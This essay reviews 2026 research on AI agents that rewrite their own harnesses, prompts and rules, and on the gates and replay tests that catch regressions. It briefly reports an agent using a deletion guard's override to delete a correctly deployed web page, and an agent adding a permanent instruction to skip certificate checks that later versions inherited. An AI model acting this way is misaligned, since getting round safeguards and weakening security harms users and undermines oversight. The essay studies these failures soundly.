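Feedback can guide an edit when it includes the failure itself. In a controlled experiment by He, a small language model answered 180 questions using three lines of instructions. It then rewrote the instructions after receiving one question it had got wrong and the correct answer. With the new instructions, it answered that question correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the other questions it had got wrong.

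On average, the revisions repaired about 10 of the model's 37 failures but broke about 44 of its 143 correct answers. More than half of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of space before answering, left out the answer line, or wrote the answer in the wrong format. One of the three original lines had told the model to keep its reasoning short and had explained how to write the final answer, and many revisions reworded that line while trying to improve something else.

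In a second study, He put the line where the editor could not change it. The same model then broke only 5 to 7 percent of its correct answers, though the two studies also differed in other ways. Protecting the line also prevented the editor from improving it.

### Edits that name the tasks they may break

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, asked an agent to predict the damage. They started with a harness that contained a single tool, for running shell commands, and let the language model GPT-5.4 improve it over ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In each round:

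1. An agent with the current harness attempts every task twice.
2. A second agent reads the records and reports why tasks failed.
3. A third agent edits the harness. For each edit it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
4. After the next round of attempts, a program compares those predictions with the results, and the loop reverts edits that did not work.

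Lin and colleagues describe each edit as a contract that the next round can prove wrong. Such a contract guarantees much less than a procedure's contract, which covers every permitted input, but an agent can write it without knowing how to specify the whole program.

The harness's score rose from 69.7 to 77.0 percent in about 32 hours. One edit addressed an image-rendering task in which the agent had produced the right file, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The editing agent added a guard to the shell tool that blocked commands that would delete finished work, and both attempts at the task then succeeded. But the guard had an override, and in a later round the agent used it to delete a web page it had just deployed correctly. The overall score had meanwhile fallen from 75.8 to 73.0 percent. The editing agent kept the guard and closed the loophole, and the next version reached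 the highest score of the run.

### From percentages to tasks

The predictions' precision is the share of named tasks that changed as predicted, and their recall is the share of actual changes that the agent had named.

| | Precision | Chance level | Recall | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Lin and colleagues also give totals for regressions over nine rounds. The agent named 43 tasks as at risk, and 5 of them broke. Another 40 tasks broke without warning.

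We can work out the fixes from the chance levels. Someone who names tasks at random will be right as often as tasks change, so a chance precision of 6.5 percent means that about 0.065 × 89 = 5.8 tasks were fixed per round. The chance recall is the share of tasks named, which gives 0.106 × 89 = 9.4. (The same calculation gives 5.0 regressions per round, matching the totals.)

| Average per round, out of 89 tasks | Fixes | Regressions |
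|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 9 | 5 |
| Actually happened | 6 | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 0.6 |

Over nine rounds, the edits fixed about 52 tasks and broke 45. The net gain of 7 roughly equals the total improvement.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent predicts fixes reliably but fails to foresee regressions. The contrast is probably less sharp, because their chance levels assume a guesser who picks from all 89 tasks. Only a failing task can be fixed, and at these scores about 24 tasks fail in a typical round. A guesser who picked from those would have a precision of about 5.8/24, or 24 percent, so the agent's 34 percent is about one and a half times chance instead of five times. Chance would be somewhat lower if we also counted tasks that passed one attempt out of two. For regressions, 5 among about 65 passing tasks gives a chance precision of 8 percent, compared with the agent's 12 percent.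 The agent made so few correct warnings that random guessing would do at least as well about one time in four.

The agent was still far more useful for making repairs than for warning of regressions. It foresaw about half of the fixes but a ninth of the regressions. One fix it did not foresee was in a database-recovery task, which started passing because of general rules written for other tasks.

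### Why the gains do not add up

After the run, Lin and colleagues put each of four evolved components into the original harness by itself. The table shows the change in percentage points from the original.

| | All 89 tasks | Easy (4) | Medium (55) | Hard (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | +5.6 | −37.5 | +5.4 | +11.6 |
| Tools only | +3.3 | −12.5 | +9.1 | −5.0 |
| Middleware only | +2.2 | +12.5 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
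| System prompt only | −2.3 | −12.5 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Sum of the four | +8.8 | −50.0 | +18.1 | −0.1 |
| All four together | +7.3 | +12.5 | +10.0 | +1.6 |

Middleware here is code that runs between the model's steps, for example to insert a warning. Lin and colleagues point out that the gains from the three helpful components sum to 11.1 points, while the full harness gained 7.3. Including the system prompt, which lowered the score by itself, reduces the sum to 8.8 and the gap to 1.5 points, little more than one task.

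That small gap combines larger ones at different difficulty levels. On medium tasks, the components together gained 8 points less than the sum of their separate gains, while on the four easy tasks they gained far more than that sum. One reason for a shortfall is that memory and tools may each fix the same task, which counts only once when they are combined. Another is that memory, middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to check its work before finishing, and Lin and colleagues found that together they use up time on repeated checks in long tasks. PRODIGY also duplicated effort when it learned three rules for one dead end.

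An edit's effect depends on which other edits are present, so a prediction attached to a single edit can't capture it. On hard tasks, the memory component alone scored 10 points higher than the full harness and would have been the best choice. But the loop chose edits by the overall score, and most tasks were of medium difficulty.

Another weakness of the overall score is that the agent improved the harness on the same tasks used to measure it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the method on a corrected version of the benchmark, with 45 tasks for making edits, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 kept for the final test. They also left out a step that searched outside sources for ideas. Across three models, the average score on the 34 new tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after the edits. They tested a different method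 on unfamiliar video games, with the agent rewriting its harness for one game at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 this way, compared with 43.3 when it could only refine its attempts with a fixed harness. But the researchers counted the best score reached during a run, so a later regression did not lower the result.

### Rules that fixed one thing and damaged another

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, had their agent write new rules for itself after a failure, without asking for predictions. A separate program that the agent could not edit decided which rules to keep. This program does automatically what Lenat did in his morning reviews of EURISKO.

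Where possible, the gate tested a rule by replaying stored sessions with the rule in force. It replayed up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, which were sessions with behaviour that had previously scored well. To pass, a rule had to raise its target score by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in at least one session, without lowering any measured score by 0.05 or more in any session.

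The gate rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 172 did not fix their target problem. The other 211, or 55 percent, fixed it but damaged something that had worked. A program that checked only whether the target problem was fixed would have kept all 211.

It is tempting to conclude that 55 percent of self-made edits cause damage, but the figure covers only rejected rules, and damage was one of just two reasons for rejection. Other denominators give very different shares:

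| Group of rules | Number | Share found to fix the target and cause damage |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected after replay | 383 | 55% |
| Fixed their target in replay | 631 | 33% |
| Judged by replay | 803 | 26% |
| Proposed | 2,306 | 9% |

The second row is the most useful for deciding whether to trust a repair that seems to work, because it shows that about a third of such repairs failed the damage test. The last row underestimates the damage because the gate tested most of the proposed rules without replay. For those rules, it checked only whether the original failure came back in the next three sessions, not whether there was damage elsewhere.

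Even the 33 percent could be too high or too low. With only two protected cases, the gate can easily miss a harmful rule. Suppose the scheduler that rounds its scores has stored 100 lists of tasks, and rounding changes the choice on 5 of them. If it replays two lists at random, it has only a 10 percent chance of including at least one of the 5. The gate can also reject a harmless rule by chance, because the agent's behavior varies between runs. If a replay involves ten scores and each has a 3 percent chance of randomly dropping by 0.05, the gate will reject a harmless rule 26 percent of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat replays to see how often the verdict changed.

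Agents with the gate scored higher than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. The agents without the gate wrote no rules, so these results don't show how much of the benefit came from rejecting bad rules.

### When accepted rules pile up

A rule that passes when tested alone can still do harm when combined with others. In one run by Tayebati and colleagues, on tasks involving everyday apps, the agent's advantage over the unmodified version fell steadily from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last. The number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and the agent was reading two and a half times as much text per step as the unmodified version. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the agent may have had too much to read, but the data do not show which.

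As a safeguard against this, the design retested all stored cases with every accepted rule in force. The retest missed the decline, and Tayebati and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The stored cases came only from sessions with a recorded failure, while the decline was spread over all the tasks. The retest checked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, but the decline was a smaller average loss. If the decline came from the agent searching through too many rules, replaying an old session might not reproduce it.

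Adding rules does not always have this effect. Three of the five runs with detailed records improved as rules accumulated. Similarly, Dispatcher-Soar had grown to 10,000 rules without slower matching.

### An editor that improves its own methods

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to reflective bootstrapping. An optimizer agent edits the harness of an executor agent, which repairs software bugs. Between rounds, the optimizer can also rewrite its own prompts, tools, notes and automatic checks, and so change how it finds the next edit.

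A first study compared optimizers with and without this freedom, and with and without a way to run a draft edit on one task before submitting it. The scores are for new tasks, using the harness that did best on a separate validation set.

| Optimizer | Could test drafts | Executor's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original harness) | – | 34.0% |
| Fixed | No | 39.2% |
| Self-editing | No | 31.8% |
| Fixed | Yes | 39.8% |
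| Self-editing | Yes | 41.1% |

Without tests, the self-editing optimizer filled its own instructions with lessons it had never checked, and none of its versions of the executor beat the original on validation. The 31.8 percent figure is therefore a second measurement of the original harness. The two measurements differ by more than two points, so the 1.3-point difference between the last two rows may be due to chance, especially as each row comes from a single run.

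Wang, Ge and colleagues also explain mathematically why tests help. Suppose a command fails either because it timed out or because its arguments were wrong, each equally likely, and the two causes need different repairs. Let *β* measure how alike the records look under the two causes, from 0 (the record reveals the cause) to 1 (it reveals nothing). An optimizer that only rereads the record will choose the wrong repair at least *β*²/4 of the time, which is 16 percent when *β* = 0.8. Experiments add new evidence. After three, each with an overlap of 0.5 on the same scale, the lowest achievable error rate is at most ½ × 0.8 × 0.5³, or 5 percent. The result concerns only the choice of repair, and the right repair may still break something else.

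Over 18 runs, only about one in ten of the tasks that an edit was meant to fix passed in the next round. The full VERSE system let optimizers test a draft on several tasks, and in 17 of 170 such tests, the draft fixed a failing task it was meant to fix.

Self-editing optimizers were no better at this, succeeding in 9 of 81 tests, compared with 8 of 89 for fixed ones. They did learn to check whether a draft would break tasks the executor could already solve. They included such a task in 34 of their 81 tests, while fixed optimizers did so in 2 of their 89. One fixed optimizer tested its drafts only on tasks the executor was failing, so no test could have revealed a regression. Its executor ended up at 34.6 percent, below the 39.2 percent achieved without the extra tools.

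This is the clearest case so far of a program learning to check what its edits leave unchanged. It is less clear whether this produced better programs. VERSE with self-editing beat the four methods it was added to in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. But adding self-editing to VERSE raised the score of the selected harness in only three cases and lowered it in five. The runs lasted six rounds, too few to show whether improvements lead to further improvements.

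AI now writes a large part of the code in such systems. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the editing agent expanded a bare shell tool to 1,364 lines and wrote the middleware around it. The optimizers in VERSE's preliminary runs made 51 tools, notes and other additions for their own use. Wang, Ge and colleagues used generative AI to help build their experiment. People still chose the tasks, set the budgets and decided how to judge a harness.

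### How much of the damage is noise

Language models often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose 12 of 89 tasks each have a 50% chance of passing. If we run all 89 twice without changing anything, on average three tasks will seem to have broken and three will seem to have been fixed, and no agent could have predicted which ones.

Wang, Ge and colleagues reran the validation tasks whose results had changed after an edit, and half of the changes did not reproduce. Among those that did, the edits had fixed 148 tasks and broken 134. Changes that reproduced could also be noise, because a task the agent passes half the time has an even chance of giving the same result again. If every change had come from such tasks, half would still have reproduced, with about as many fixes as regressions. So noise could account for more than half of the changes, but not all of them, because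 the best harness raised the score on newer tasks in five languages from 27.4 to 37.7 percent.

Noise only partly explains why the agent warned of just 5 of the 45 regressions. If half of the 45 were noise and all five warnings concerned real regressions, the agent foresaw about 22 percent of the real ones. Noise would explain every miss only if the other 40 regressions were all noise.

He's experiment with the three lines of instructions gives firmer evidence that edits do real damage. Rescoring the unchanged instructions under the same conditions gave the same 180 answers, so the 44 answers lost in a typical revision were due to the edit. However, the model was small and the edit was crude, so the rate should not be assumed to hold for larger agents.

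Distinguishing damage from noise takes many attempts. A good chance of detecting that one task's success rate has dropped from 90 to 70 percent requires about 60 attempts with each version. For 89 tasks, that is more than 10,000 attempts per edit. The agents in these studies made one to four attempts per task.

### Predict, test, retest and undo

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, list improving a harness without regressions among the open problems of the field. The methods above suggest a working procedure all the same:

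1. Before testing an edit, write down what it should fix and what it might break.
2. Run it on those tasks and on protected cases that work now.
3. From time to time, rerun all stored cases with every accepted edit in place.
4. Undo any edit that fails, and keep the earlier versions.

*Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sensibly adds to the second step a requirement for evidence that the edit was triggered. If an agent adds advice about opening locked doors and no test contains a locked door, a clean result is no evidence about the effect of that advice. In their system, the agent that makes the edit also writes the conditions for accepting it and judges whether they are met. No outside program checks its verdict, so the agent might choose easy conditions or read the results generously.

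The procedure replaces much of the prediction that the frame problem seemed to require, but if there are too many stored cases to run, the program still has to choose the ones the edit might affect. The agent's own list of tasks at risk may be a poor guide, because in the one experiment that measured such lists, they were little better than chance. Running every stored case is safer where practical. Even with a handful of replays, Tayebati and colleagues' gate and repairs raised costs by 72 percent, and runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

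Any set of stored test cases will miss some damage. An edit may change behaviour that nobody thought to test. Small losses can also add up unnoticed if each version is compared only with the one before. Ten edits that each lower the score by 0.04 will all pass a limit of 0.05, but together they lower it by 0.4. Comparing each version with the original scores prevents this, but only for the stored cases. Undoing an edit also does not retract a message that the agent sent while the edit was in force.

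The measurements can be wrong. While developing their gate, Tayebati and colleagues found that the model scoring the agent had been marking it down for using the gate's own tools. This penalty appeared in 14 percent of the explanations they sampled, and they corrected the scoring instructions. A program that relied on the original scores might have learned to stop using its safeguards.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such risks, describes a case in which researchers gave a self-improving agent test tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates. The agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. Reverting edits that lower the score would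 not have removed the instruction, because the original tests rewarded it.

Pu and colleagues also point out that when a program changes the way it improves itself, its earlier checks may no longer be valid. The experiments described here mostly avoid this problem by preventing the program from changing its final evaluation. The agent in Agentic Harness Engineering could read its test results but not alter the testing program, and VERSE's optimizers could rewrite their own methods but not the rule that selected the best harness. Lenat had protected part of EURISKO from modification for the same reason.
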